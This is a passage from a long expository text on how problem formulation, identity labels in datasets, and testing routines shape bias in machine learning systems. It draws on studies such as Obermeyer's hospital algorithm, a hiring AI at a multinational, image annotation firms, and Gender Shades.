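This is strong evidence that problem formulation affects bias. The patients and the inputs were the same, so the near doubling in the Black share can only come from what the researchers trained each model to predict. The table also shows why a sensible company might choose to predict cost, since that model was the best at finding expensive patients and saving money was part of the purpose. Predicting avoidable costs would arguably have suited that purpose better, because these care programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises.

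The company didn't create the spending gap, but by choosing cost as the target, it turned a gap in past care into a gap in who would get help next. The whole industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, compared ten widely used programs, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar programs.

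We also don't know how the manufacturer chose its target. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a working model but had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis, so they can't tell us whether anyone there had argued for a different target. Passi and Barocas watched people choose a target, but they had no working model to test.

Doctors had the patients' records but mostly followed the score, so they did little to correct the software's mistakes. Patients who scored above the 55th percentile went to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them in the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the paper's own test the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

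The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, and changed nothing else, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This trial used past data, and the paper discussed changes to the product as future work.

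### Top performers and match scores

The hospital program took its label from insurance claims, but companies that build hiring systems often have to rely on opinions about employees, and they may have fairness in mind from the start. In *Hiring Algorithms*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) studied one such case at a large multinational in Europe, which they call MultiCo. From October 2018 to April 2019, they spent 726 hours watching people at work, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 32 formal and 18 informal interviews.

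MultiCo sold consumer goods and received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 graduate trainee posts. To reduce bias, its human resources (HR) staff already removed CVs before selection events, gave training in unconscious bias, and pressed managers who rejected someone for a poor "cultural fit" to explain what they meant. Managers joked about "the bias-police". HR bought an AI system to make the process fairer, which makes MultiCo very different from CarCorp.

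The system came from a vendor, "NeuroYou", which promised to eliminate bias. Applicants played short computer games that measured traits such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks, and recorded video answers to questions. To turn those measurements into a prediction, MultiCo needed examples of success. HR chose 40 top performers by their appraisal scores and asked them to play the games and record the videos. More than 350 trainee candidates did the same.

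MultiCo's own AI team used the results to build a profile of a top performer. Each new applicant received a match percentage, which measured how much their traits overlapped with that profile. A score of 95% meant that an applicant closely resembled 40 people whom MultiCo had already hired and rated highly, though it is easy to misread as a 95% chance of doing well in the job. People whom the company had wrongly turned away could not contribute to the profile.

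The trial also seemed to expose a bias towards extraverts. Assessors tended to choose them, but the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers concluded that assessors weren't always judging people on what made them successful, and repeated this at every final panel to win managers over. They may have been right, but they were using appraisals, which are normally managers' judgments, to show that managers' judgment was unreliable. If the appraisals were biased, the profile would have the same bias, and comparing it with assessors' choices couldn't reveal that. Forty people is also a small sample for a profile that had to cover four programmes in ten locations.

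The AI team calculated a threshold from the trial, and HR agreed to reject everyone below it. The single cut-off was supposed to guarantee that every applicant faced the same test, but within months staff were varying it. They could require at least 85% for the management programme in Germany because it was so popular, but had to be less selective for the supply programme in the UK. They also made exceptions for languages or educational background, and sometimes asked "Can we give him a chance?" about a person who had just missed the threshold.

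So whether an applicant counted as suitable depended partly on how many other people had applied. Two applicants with identical scores could get different answers because they had applied in different countries. The recruiters had good reasons for this, since managers had posts to fill, but the applicants couldn't have known those reasons.

Everyone involved wanted a fair process, but they had different ideas of what that meant. The HR manager wanted consistency, so she asked the AI team for thresholds that took account of each programme and stayed fixed for the whole recruitment cycle. Her recruiters wanted room for local needs. Many applicants cared more about accuracy and having a proper chance to show what they could do. Some said they didn't recognise themselves in their results, or that they had just been playing a game. One rejected applicant opened a second account with another email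 address and scored much better. HR rejected him again on the grounds that he had gained an unfair advantage.

Managers thought it unfair to overrule people who knew a candidate. A sales manager was furious when the system rejected his intern, who had already done well in the job. The intern had scored 30% and admitted that he couldn't concentrate. Other managers worried about "cloning people", and a few began to look for qualities that the games didn't measure.

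The AI team cared most about whether recruiters applied the system to everyone in the same way. It found that one group of applicants had skipped the algorithm and that a recruiter had used the wrong version for an extra week. The manager in charge of analysis considered this unfair to the applicants, and it also spoiled her comparison of hiring before and after the system.

By spring 2019, HR and the AI team were arguing about whether the system worked. Assessors had turned down applicants with match scores of 92%, while a man who had bypassed the filter got an offer from the sales programme in Spain, even though his scores would normally have ruled him out. The HR manager suspected the algorithm, and the analysis manager suspected the assessors. These mismatches couldn't settle the dispute because the company couldn't see how the people it rejected would have done in the job, so each side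 could go on treating its own measure of a good candidate as the correct one.

The study is short and preliminary, and it leaves open whether any of this biased the model. The researchers didn't compare results by gender or any other demographic group, and nobody checked whether the new trainees were more alike. MultiCo was a customer of an AI company, so its practices may not be typical of firms that develop AI for sale. But MultiCo chose the top performers and moved the threshold, and a vendor could test its software thoroughly without examining those decisions.

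### Experts in and out of the loop

In a study published in 2021, the same three researchers followed developers for two years as they built a machine learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers at first wanted to exclude recruitment experts, so that they could identify suitable candidates from the data without the experts' preconceptions. But the system also had to be useful to those experts, so the developers alternated between excluding and including their knowledge, and ended up with a practice that combined the two. Working on the system also made both developers and experts reconsider how they reached their own conclusions. Van den Broek's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), which draws on three years with a hiring-AI vendor and its main client, likewise describes such systems as something people keep negotiating after launch.

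Bringing experts back may not reduce bias. They may notice that a proxy is foolish, as Sappington did with the insurer, but they may also reintroduce the preferences that the company bought the software to remove. The two-year study explains how the developers came to rely on experts again. Showing which effect was larger would require comparing the system's decisions with and without the experts' contribution.

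At the medical start-up, experts had less influence. The team regarded machine learning as knowledge that applied everywhere and radiology as "domain knowledge", which it could buy when needed. One colleague asked a radiologist how he recognised a particular feature of lung nodules. The radiologist said he compared each one with others he had seen over years of experience. The colleague told the team that software could get the same diagnosis from the edges in the image. The chief executive summed up the plan as hiring radiologists to annotate, then building. No one was sure what a full-time radiologist would do there.

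Patients had even less say. After the team's one practising doctor read out a letter from a man whose tumour he had found when others had missed it, someone proposed a committee of patients, including people with a late or missed diagnosis of lung cancer. Team members couldn't agree on which patients to recruit, and the idea lapsed. According to *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, they hadn't settled whether the product was for smokers or non-smokers, for older or younger people, or for patients nearby or in developing countries. But they were already training models on public collections of chest scans, so those collections determined which patients the software learned from.

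## How identity categories and labels enter the data

A team that downloads a public collection of pictures also gets its labels. Often, someone who never met the person in the picture chose the value in the "sex" or "ethnicity" column from a list that someone else had written, even though these values look like plain facts about the person.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe how categories and labels enter the data at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and the other in Sofia. They spent several weeks there in 2019 and held 24 interviews, including some with managers of larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images. One project in Sofia shows most of the steps between a product idea and a column of data.

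### From a request to a column

A Bulgarian computer vision company wanted a face recognition model for mobile phones. It sent the Sofia annotation company everyday pictures, such as selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat, and asked for a label on every face. The founder of the annotation company, whom the researchers call Eva, knew what the product was, but not where the pictures came from or whether the people in them knew about this use. Her annotators generally knew very little about what clients did with their work.

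So the purpose of the label had already been lost. Recognising a face means matching it to a particular person, which doesn't obviously require knowing that person's ethnicity. The client may have wanted to check that its model worked equally well for everyone, or to build software that guesses the ethnicity of strangers. The column would look the same either way, although many people would object only to the second use.

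The client sent its schema, the written list of categories and permitted values, in a short email. For each face, the annotators had to draw a box, choose male or female, and pick one of four age bands and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no "other" or "can't tell" option.

None of the seven categories fit a Vietnamese or Nigerian face. None clearly fit the annotators either, since about 98% of the Sofia company's workers were refugees from the Middle East. Anyone who didn't fit had to be recorded under a category that didn't describe them, and nobody asked the people in the pictures how they would describe themselves. The age bands also overlapped, so a 16-year-old counted as both a boy and a man.

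The email included no instructions for telling, for example, a Korean face from a Japanese one. When the researcher pressed the annotators, they said the work was easy. Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes, apparently to point out wrinkles, and said "Everything is clear!" He also remembered the lower age limit for "woman" as 15, although it was 16 in the email. He considered the project easier to manage than others because no annotator had asked him a question.

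We shouldn't make too much of Ali's confidence, because many of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, and the researchers had to simplify their questions and sometimes got simplified answers. But the dataset didn't record annotators' doubts anyway, so a face that someone puzzled over for a minute would look the same in the data as one that was easy to label.

In the quality checks that followed, Ali corrected the boxes and Eva checked the work as a whole. A checker can see whether a box is in the right place, but has to judge ethnicity from the same picture the annotator used. The check can therefore catch carelessness without showing that the category is right. Staff at both companies and the outside managers mostly defined quality as doing what the client expects.

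If the annotators were unsure about a label, Eva said, they would ask the client, and she usually accepted the answer because the client's interpretation was normally "the one that makes sense". Many other projects settle disagreements by having several annotators label each picture and keeping the majority's answer. That seems more democratic, but it also removes information. In an invented example, 30% of the annotators in a large pool would label a certain kind of face differently from the rest. If three of them, chosen at random, vote on each face, the minority view wins with probability

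3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

A view held by 30% of the annotators appears in about 22% of the labels, and in only 8% when each face gets eleven votes. Paying for more annotators makes the labels more consistent, and someone looking at the finished labels would conclude that almost everyone agreed.

Miceli and colleagues found that the annotation companies they studied kept no record of who had made labeling decisions or on what grounds. An engineer who opens the file therefore sees "female" and "Korean" but cannot tell who chose those labels, what the alternatives were or how sure anyone was.

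These losses could hide bias. If the annotators enter Middle Eastern faces as Caucasian and the model often fails on those faces, a test that uses the same column would average the failures into the results for a much larger group. But nobody outside the client tested its model, so we don't know whether this happened.

### Race and gender in 92 databases

The Sofia schema was not unusually crude for the field. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues examined the documentation of 92 image databases that researchers use to build and test facial analysis software. Some databases described only the overall mix of people, while others had a race or gender label for each picture.

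The databases repeatedly used the same two gender categories, male and female, but the researchers found no consistent scheme for race. This inconsistency makes it hard to combine two databases or even compare results from them, a problem CarCorp also had with its suppliers' credit scores. The vast majority of the databases cited no source for their categories and didn't explain how anyone had assigned them.

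Scheuerman and colleagues studied documents, and the people who built a database may have thought carefully about its categories even if they didn't document their sources. But a company that downloads the database can't tell whether they did. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), a study of 114 computer vision datasets, suggests that the omissions reflect the field's priorities. It found that dataset authors valued efficiency over care, and impartiality over describing their own standpoint.

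### Where the labeller stands

Positionality is the way a person's background and place in an organisation shape what they notice and how they categorise. The idea comes from feminist theories of knowledge, which hold that everyone sees the world from a particular position and should state that position when claiming to be objective. It applies equally to the engineer who writes a schema and the annotator who fills it in.

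*Products of Positionality* (2024), by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Brubaker, is about how workers at technology companies shape the identity concepts in computer vision. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), by Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker, is about the people clients hire to collect and label the data. In *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues read this work as showing that the positionality of the people who make these systems ends up in the systems.

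For the 2025 study, the researchers interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies. Clients expected these workers to be fast and objective, almost like computers, but the workers brought their own ideas of identity to both labelling and collecting data. Collection is easy to overlook. If a hypothetical client asks for pictures of people in formal clothes, each worker has to decide what counts as formal before any annotator sees a picture, and the people they leave out won't appear as errors.

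Scheuerman and colleagues found that social biases could result when a client's instructions ignored positionality, the way people's social position shapes how they see things. They also described a gap between what workers saw and what clients expected. A client who marks a label as wrong may just see the picture differently. The researchers therefore want data projects to acknowledge the standpoint behind a label instead of trying to remove that standpoint.

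As with Bowker and Star's categories, finding a standpoint behind a label doesn't show that the label is unfair by any particular standard. Murray-Rust and colleagues would stop using the word "bias" for most of what language models do, because there is no agreed standard for what makes a novel good or an opinion sensible. A standard is easier to find when a face classifier makes more mistakes on one group than on others.

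Tracing one person's standpoint into a finished product is much harder, for reasons Scheuerman (2024) describes in *In the Walled Garden*. Over three studies, Scheuerman spoke to 86 people in the industry and did more than 400 hours of interviews and observation. Recruiting through social media failed, so Scheuerman relied on personal contacts, hired freelancers on Upwork as interviewees, and spent a long time winning over the chief executive of a data production company. Many of the technology workers knew little about the history of their company's computer vision products, and often had never learned why a category was there. Most of the contract workers who applied the categories weren't allowed to say whom they worked for.

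### Annotators and their clients

One common explanation for biased labels is that annotators are biased. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) argues that online platforms treat annotators as interchangeable, and that clients usually choose them by quality scores rather than by knowledge or lived experience. When the task is to recognise hate speech, for example, the annotators' values shape what the model learns, but nobody records whose values they were. Arzberger and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that whether a text seems fair depends partly on the reader. On this view, a company should recruit a wider range of annotators and document who they are.

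Miceli and colleagues think this puts too much of the blame on annotators, who have the least power. At the companies they visited, annotators mostly applied categories that clients had chosen, and questions went up a chain of command. In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a doubt asked a reviewer. The reviewer could ask a team leader, who could ask the quality department, which could ask the client. Each level could overrule the ones below it, and annotators seldom settled a question among themselves.

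Unusually, the client for one project in Buenos Aires let the annotation company invent the categories. The client, a large local corporation, wanted someone to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station. Six staff worked from an hour of video. Some lost count almost immediately, so they agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category.

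These are sensible questions, and the answers depend on what the count is for. But the corporation was trying out several annotation companies before signing a contract, and the staff tried to guess what it wanted. Nati, the quality analyst, described trying to think like the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled being completely sure of her interpretation on an earlier job until the client rejected it, and then concluding that she had been wrong all along. Naturalization, in Bowker and Star's sense, normally takes time, but here a correction from the client was enough to produce it.

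Money also limited the checks. Having each annotator count only one type of vehicle saved time but meant nobody else would count the same vehicles. Nati said the client wouldn't pay for cross-checking. In Sofia, the annotators earned a fee per picture, or sometimes per label, so time spent questioning a category presumably earned them nothing.

Some people in Sofia saw a problem with the face project. Eva called it one of the most controversial in her portfolio and thought such projects raised moral questions, but she doubted that clients would spend time or money on those questions. Anna, an intern assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients preferred a supplier who "doesn't ask too many questions". She also thought the company lacked the vocabulary to explain the subtleties of race and gender to workers whose first language was different. These are a supplier's impressions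 of its clients, and we don't have the clients' own views because the Berlin firm in the study wasn't a client of any of the annotation companies.

Miceli and colleagues also chose their sites partly for their clear hierarchies, which would make it easier to trace decisions to particular people. They expected conflicts over power to be more visible there, since both companies employed people from poor or vulnerable groups. Given how they chose the sites, it isn't surprising that they found a chain of command. Annotators' own judgment could matter more on a crowdsourcing platform, where thousands of people work alone and may never speak to a supervisor.

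The two explanations are compatible because they concern different decisions. The client decides which answers are possible, and the annotator chooses among them. No annotator in Sofia could have entered "Arab". A more varied team wouldn't have changed that, though it might have changed how often annotators chose "Caucasian" for the same face.

Researchers can measure the annotators' share directly. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a project called NLPositionality, in which people from many different groups relabel an existing dataset and the researchers see whose answers best match the original labels. To measure the client's share, researchers would have to give the same annotators the same pictures with two different schemas, then train a model on each set of labels. Miceli and colleagues didn't do this, so although their fieldwork gives good evidence that clients control the categories,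 it doesn't measure how much bias in a trained model results from that control.

### Shared benchmarks and unlabelled data

Some categories come from outside the company through benchmarks, which are shared datasets with agreed tasks and answers that researchers use to compare models. In *Pixels and Weights* (2025), Engdahl followed the construction of one benchmark as part of an ethnography of computer vision laboratories. The scientists needed standards for choosing daily activities, turning them into data, annotating the data and testing models on the result. They also had to do a lot of less visible work to keep everyone cooperating and applying the standards in the same way.

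A list of daily activities has no column for race or gender, but it still reflects a judgment about whose day is ordinary, and other teams get that judgment along with the benchmark. Engdahl also studied scientists who adapt models trained elsewhere for local use, which is another way one group's categories reach people who had no say in them. The study shows how much negotiation a benchmark can take, but it looked at research laboratories. Companies with customers and launch dates may face different pressures, so we can't assume they negotiate in the same way.

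In unsupervised learning, a program looks for patterns in data that nobody has labelled. In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker (2019) tested whether a company could avoid all this by using that method, running two experiments on Facebook data in a university laboratory. Bowker also wrote *Sorting Things Out* with Star.

The first experiment used an unsupervised topic model, which needed no labels, to find out what people were seeing in their Facebook news feeds. The researchers still had to make a series of decisions.

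Bechmann and Bowker had to set the number of topics before the program could start. As a hypothetical example, if a small religious community's posts make up 1% of the feed, a model with ten topics may well group them under "family" or "events", while a model with two hundred might give them their own topic. The researchers also had to clean the text, which meant deciding in advance what counted as meaningful. They list other choices that can exclude people, such as translating everything into one language or removing users who post unusually often or seldom. At the end, the program produced unnamed groups of words, which a person had to interpret and sort into broader classes. Bechmann and Bowker conclude that this "seemingly unsupervised model becomes extremely supervised".

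The second experiment used labels from the start. The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a man or a woman had uploaded a picture, using random Facebook pictures rather than portraits. The only possible answers were male and female. If a man uploads a picture of flowers and the network predicts a woman, that counts as a mistake. A developer could tune the network to make fewer such mistakes, or conclude that the two categories are too crude for what people photograph. Bechmann and Bowker suggest examining these errors for less stereotypical subgroups to include when retraining.

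They present both experiments as illustrations, and they didn't measure how much each choice changed the results for any group. We also don't know whether Facebook's engineers worked this way. But the argument about topic models doesn't depend on what Facebook did, because anyone who uses one has to decide how many topics to look for and what each one means.

### When coarse categories make sense

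Engineers often have good reasons to choose a short list of categories, and critics have supplied some of the best evidence for them. Annotators at both companies that Miceli and colleagues visited said that clear instructions and fewer classes made their work easier. Long lists take longer to apply and check, and deadlines in Sofia were sometimes so short that annotators struggled to meet them.

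Annotators also need to apply labels consistently. On another project in Sofia, they marked damage to cars for a client that apparently worked for insurers. They had to decide where a scratch ended and how serious it was, and two careful people could easily disagree. Eva held meetings to align their judgments. Without these meetings, the model would have learned a mixture of personal habits, and a driver's assessment might have depended on who had labelled similar scratches. Bechmann and Bowker similarly argue that forms with too few categories don't produce useful information, while too many categories make the people filling them in more biased or more random.

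Sample size is the strongest argument when a team wants to compare error rates. If a model makes errors on 10% of a group, and the team tests it on *n* people from that group, the margin of error on the measured rate is roughly

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*).

If 1,000 test faces are split evenly between two groups, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points for each. With twenty groups of 50, it is 8.3 points, so a real gap of five points could easily go unnoticed. The Sofia schema has only two sexes, four age bands and seven ethnicities, but these make 56 combinations. A thousand faces would give about 18 for each combination, with a margin of around 14 points.

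This argument supports using broad groups in the analysis, but not necessarily collecting only broad labels. A team can merge "Korean" and "Japanese" later, but it can't split "Caucasian" without relabelling the pictures. The Sofia schema was also oddly uneven in its detail. Annotators had to tell three East Asian nationalities apart by their faces, but they had no labels for most of the Middle East, Africa or South-East Asia. Cost and sample size don't explain that choice of labels very well.

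The law gives engineers another reason to use standard categories, because a company that wants to check for unlawful discrimination needs to record the groups the law protects. Bechmann and Bowker criticise crude categories but insist on recording these groups, because a team that leaves race or gender out of its data can't correct for discrimination based on them. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the hospital program disadvantaged Black patients only because they had data on each patient's race. Companies often lack such data when they test their models.

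But protected groups differ between countries, and Bechmann and Bowker warn that an American standard can miss groups that matter in India, Egypt or Korea. The Bulgarian client had a box for "Afroamerican" but none for Turks or Roma, the country's two largest minorities, so the client probably didn't take its list from local discrimination law.

The case for coarse categories is much weaker when the product sorts people. A team that compares error rates for men and women learns something useful even if a few people in the sample are neither. But software that labels every face male or female will be wrong about a non-binary person every time. If the test data has the same two categories, some of those errors will count as correct answers. According to Scheuerman, Google removed gender labels from its computer vision models after academics criticised them for excluding trans and non-binary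 people, and other companies soon did the same.

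## How testing routines decide which bias is seen

Even when a dataset has categories, a team must decide whether to use them when it tests the model. A disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each group. These groups are usually demographic, but a team can split its results by anything it has recorded, including the lighting in a photograph.

### How a model can pass and still fail a group

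Suppose a company will launch a face recognition product if it gets at least 95% of its test faces right. The test has 1,000 faces, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The model makes mistakes on 2% of group A and 30% of group B, which gives

errors = 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.30 = 18 + 30 = 48

accuracy = (1,000 − 48) / 1,000 = 95.2%.

The product passes, although it gets nearly a third of group B wrong. The 95% bar allows 50 errors, regardless of which group they fall in. If the model had made no errors on group A, it could have got half of group B wrong and still passed.

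The result also depends on who is in the test. With 500 faces from each group, the same model would make 10 + 150 = 160 errors and score 84%, and the company would have to delay the launch.

Comparing A with B exposes the 30%, but that figure is an average too. Suppose group B consists of 50 men and 50 women, and the model makes 3 of its 30 errors on the men and 27 on the women. Its error rate is 6% for the men and 54% for the women. A team that compared only A and B would find a fault but think it affected everyone in group B, and might spend half its budget on extra pictures of the men. A team that split group B by whether people wore glasses might find 15 errors in each half and learn nothing more. The model makes the same 30 errors in each case, but what the team learns about them depends on the categories it chose.

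### Three products with good averages

Products on sale in 2017 had errors much like these. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The existing test collections contained few women with dark skin. They made up 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, a benchmark that a US government agency had released as geographically diverse.

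Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each category includes a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist rated each face on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker.

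| Share of faces mislabelled | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The Face++ figures show why the researchers combined sex with skin type. The program's error rate was 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, but nearly all the errors on darker faces were on women. The program was slightly more accurate on dark-skinned men than on light-skinned men. A tester who split the results by skin type alone might have concluded that it worked badly for dark-skinned men.

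An older test collection could have hidden much of this. If Microsoft's program had made errors at the same four rates on the mix of people in IJB-A, its overall error would have been

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%,

or about a third of the 6.3% it scored on the parliamentarians. The true figure might have been different, because the photographs in IJB-A are less uniform than official portraits.

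Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the African parliaments had published worse photographs by looking at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in those portraits and nobody else.

The study tested finished products from outside, so it doesn't show how the companies had tested them. None of the three companies published accuracy figures for any gender benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru say that a company might use its overall results to argue that such a product was ready for sale, but they don't show that any of these companies did. Staff may have missed the gap, or known about it and released the product anyway.

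By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. On the same portraits, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. The three companies updated their systems quickly, which suggests that these gaps weren't especially hard to reduce, at least on portraits of this kind.

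### What counts as a good answer

The choice of measure can change a result as much as the choice of faces. When IBM ran its own version of the test on its new product, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while outside testers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence, and the outside testers counted all of them. A customer who discards doubtful answers might reasonably prefer IBM's figure. But in 2017 the program's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women, so discarding doubtful answers could well leave more of them than of other groups without an answer.

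*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) examines how teams make such choices, based on work with 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed product managers from all ten teams. Seven teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops, where they designed a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Six of the seven made language software, such as text prediction, chatbots and meeting summaries. The researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning in the two to six weeks between workshops, but none did.

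Some products have standard measures. Speech recognition is judged by the share of words the software gets wrong, and chatbots now have public bias benchmarks. But most of these teams had no standard measure. The text prediction team normally counted how often people accepted its suggestions, but one of its managers objected that "usage is not a success metric". A group might accept many suggestions because they are good, or because its members find typing difficult and will put up with poor ones. The team had invented new measures of how good the output was and how catastrophic its failures were. Other teams had also invented measures, but couldn't agree on whether to use them for the evaluation.

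The sharpest dispute was in a team building software to detect fraudulent money transfers. The fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to flag almost every client. One team member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight", and that the team eventually gave in to the commercial side. The technical manager said that "in our case the customer defines what is the best metric". The customers were the companies that ran the transfer services, and nobody consulted the people whose payments the software might wrongly block.

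Madaio and colleagues present this as a case of business priorities shaping a test, which it clearly is. It's less clear that this harmed the people making payments, because the commercial side wanted fewer clients flagged, which probably also meant fewer false accusations. But the two sides were arguing about the total number of flags, and a smaller number could still fall mostly on one group.

### Which groups make the list

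The teams argued most about which groups to test. Each team could name far more groups than a single evaluation could cover, and its members proposed several ways to choose.

Many participants wanted to start with the groups that would suffer the worst harm, but they had no routine way of asking those groups, so they had to guess. One participant suggested multiplying the severity of each harm by the share of users affected. Under that rule, a fault that scores 10 for severity and affects 1% of users gets 0.1, while a fault that scores 1 and affects 30% gets 0.3. The milder fault therefore ranks higher because it affects more people.

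Others favoured groups that would be easy to test or help. One team gave top priority to people who dictate their CVs, partly because it was already working with the company's accessibility group. A member of the text prediction team recalled that problems with British English had been quick to fix. But Madaio and colleagues point out that software doesn't usually serve speakers of British English badly.

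Some participants asked how a fault would look in a newspaper headline, which favours groups who can make a complaint go viral. But this commercial test can still draw attention to the people most at risk. One participant who compared British English with African-American language ranked African-American language higher for both harm and damage to the company's reputation.

Finally, teams looked at their markets. Almost every team worked at a company that ranked countries or languages in tiers by business value and launched in the top tier first. A manager worried that speakers of a third-tier language might get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind. Participants said launches followed sales opportunities and didn't seem to depend on fairness tests, although launching in stages could give a team time to learn from one place before moving to the next.

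One participant wanted the company to provide a list of groups that every team had to consider. That would save teams from writing their own lists, but any omission would affect every product. Madaio and colleagues doubt that a central list would be free of the same commercial priorities.

The list of groups to test can also be too long. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them at technology companies and in the United States. They note that five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations, more than a small team can check. Some interviewees used customers' written complaints to decide where to look. Others tested a group and found a problem, but the policy team then asked why they were testing for it when the company had no policy on that group. A substantial minority had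 shelved work on groups that their company didn't expect them to examine.

These interviews and workshops are limited evidence. Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about fairness, so their participants were probably more interested in the subject than most engineers. The teams also designed their evaluations at the researchers' request, and the study ended before any team ran its evaluation. It shows how people reason about which bias to look for, but not what a better list would have found.

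### Test data that leave out the difficult cases

A team with good measures and a sensible list still needs examples from each group. Several teams in the workshops considered asking their own colleagues for data, because their companies had no approved way to collect demographic information from users. One participant pointed out that the test would then include only people who "type like us, talk like us". Another team noted that its colleagues' data would be mostly in English.

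In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), practitioners at a Brazilian company described similar shortcuts. The title adapts the programmers' term "code smell", which is a sign, such as duplicated code, that a program may have a deeper fault. Code smells often point to technical debt, the extra work a team will face later because it took a shortcut now. The paper uses "fairness debt" for the long-term consequences of development decisions that may lead to discrimination and become harder to undo with time. A "bias smell" is a sign that such debt may be building up.

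The company sells software services and has about 1,200 employees. The researchers chose four of its projects because staff were available and the company allowed it. One project translated Brazilian Sign Language from video, and another guided a robot that applied lipstick for people with motor or visual impairments. The third used language models in education, and the fourth modelled industrial processes for a state-controlled oil and gas company.

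In June and early July 2024, the researchers collected accounts from 25 people, including data scientists, designers, programmers and testers. Most gave short interviews, and three who couldn't take part in recorded sessions wrote their answers. One researcher also followed two of the company's Slack groups, with 77 and 30 members, for three periods between 2024 and 2026. The researchers also read testing documents from the oil and gas project. They derived six indicators from all this material.

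| Indicator | What practitioners noticed |
|---|---|
| Context oversimplification | The data leave out conditions that the system will meet in use |
| Dataset imbalance | Some classes or groups have far fewer examples than others |
| Metrics inadequacies | The chosen measure hides uneven performance |
| Ad hoc testing | The team tests informally, or has no plan to test for fairness |
| Individual diversity unawareness | The team assumes that its users are all alike |
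| Homogeneous team composition | Team members have similar backgrounds and overlook the same things |

The most concrete remarks concern the first indicator. One team member described giving a model pictures of people against a white background or a colour that contrasted with their clothes and skin. This makes the task easier, but the speaker acknowledged that the system wouldn't yet recognise people in a crowded shopping centre. Another said that removing the colour from every picture would get the system working but might cause trouble later.

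Shortcuts like these can keep a disaggregated evaluation from revealing bias. Suppose every video in a sign-language project, including those set aside for testing, shows hands against a contrasting wall. The system may then score equally well for people with dark and light skin, because no test video shows dark hands in front of dark furniture. Adding more groups to the table of results wouldn't expose the problem. The Gender Shades portraits were also unusually easy to classify, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

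The team member who talked about plain backgrounds also warned that, with an unbalanced dataset, a model's average accuracy can reach 90% and look fine until someone notices that the model has misclassified an entire class. Another participant complained about testing a model on the same data it had learned from, which rewards memorisation. A third said people hadn't yet defined an approach to testing because the field was still new.

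Some of these shortcuts are reasonable. A prototype has to work in limited conditions first, and starting with plain backgrounds is normal. But the team may forget the simplification or never get the time to remove it. De Souza Santos and colleagues caution that a smell doesn't mean a system is unfair.

The study recorded what practitioners perceived and didn't measure bias in any model, so we don't know whether the projects with more smells produced worse models. The interviewers also read out a list of eight kinds of bias, including training bias and testing bias, and asked whether people had seen them, so it's not surprising that training data and testing came up in the answers. The supporting evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests. The one Slack discussion quoted under metrics was about whether efficiency should matter as much as accuracy and how AI could reduce carbon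 emissions, which has little to do with unequal treatment. The only testing documents came from an industrial project, where demographic groups probably mattered least.

### Why data on race are so often missing

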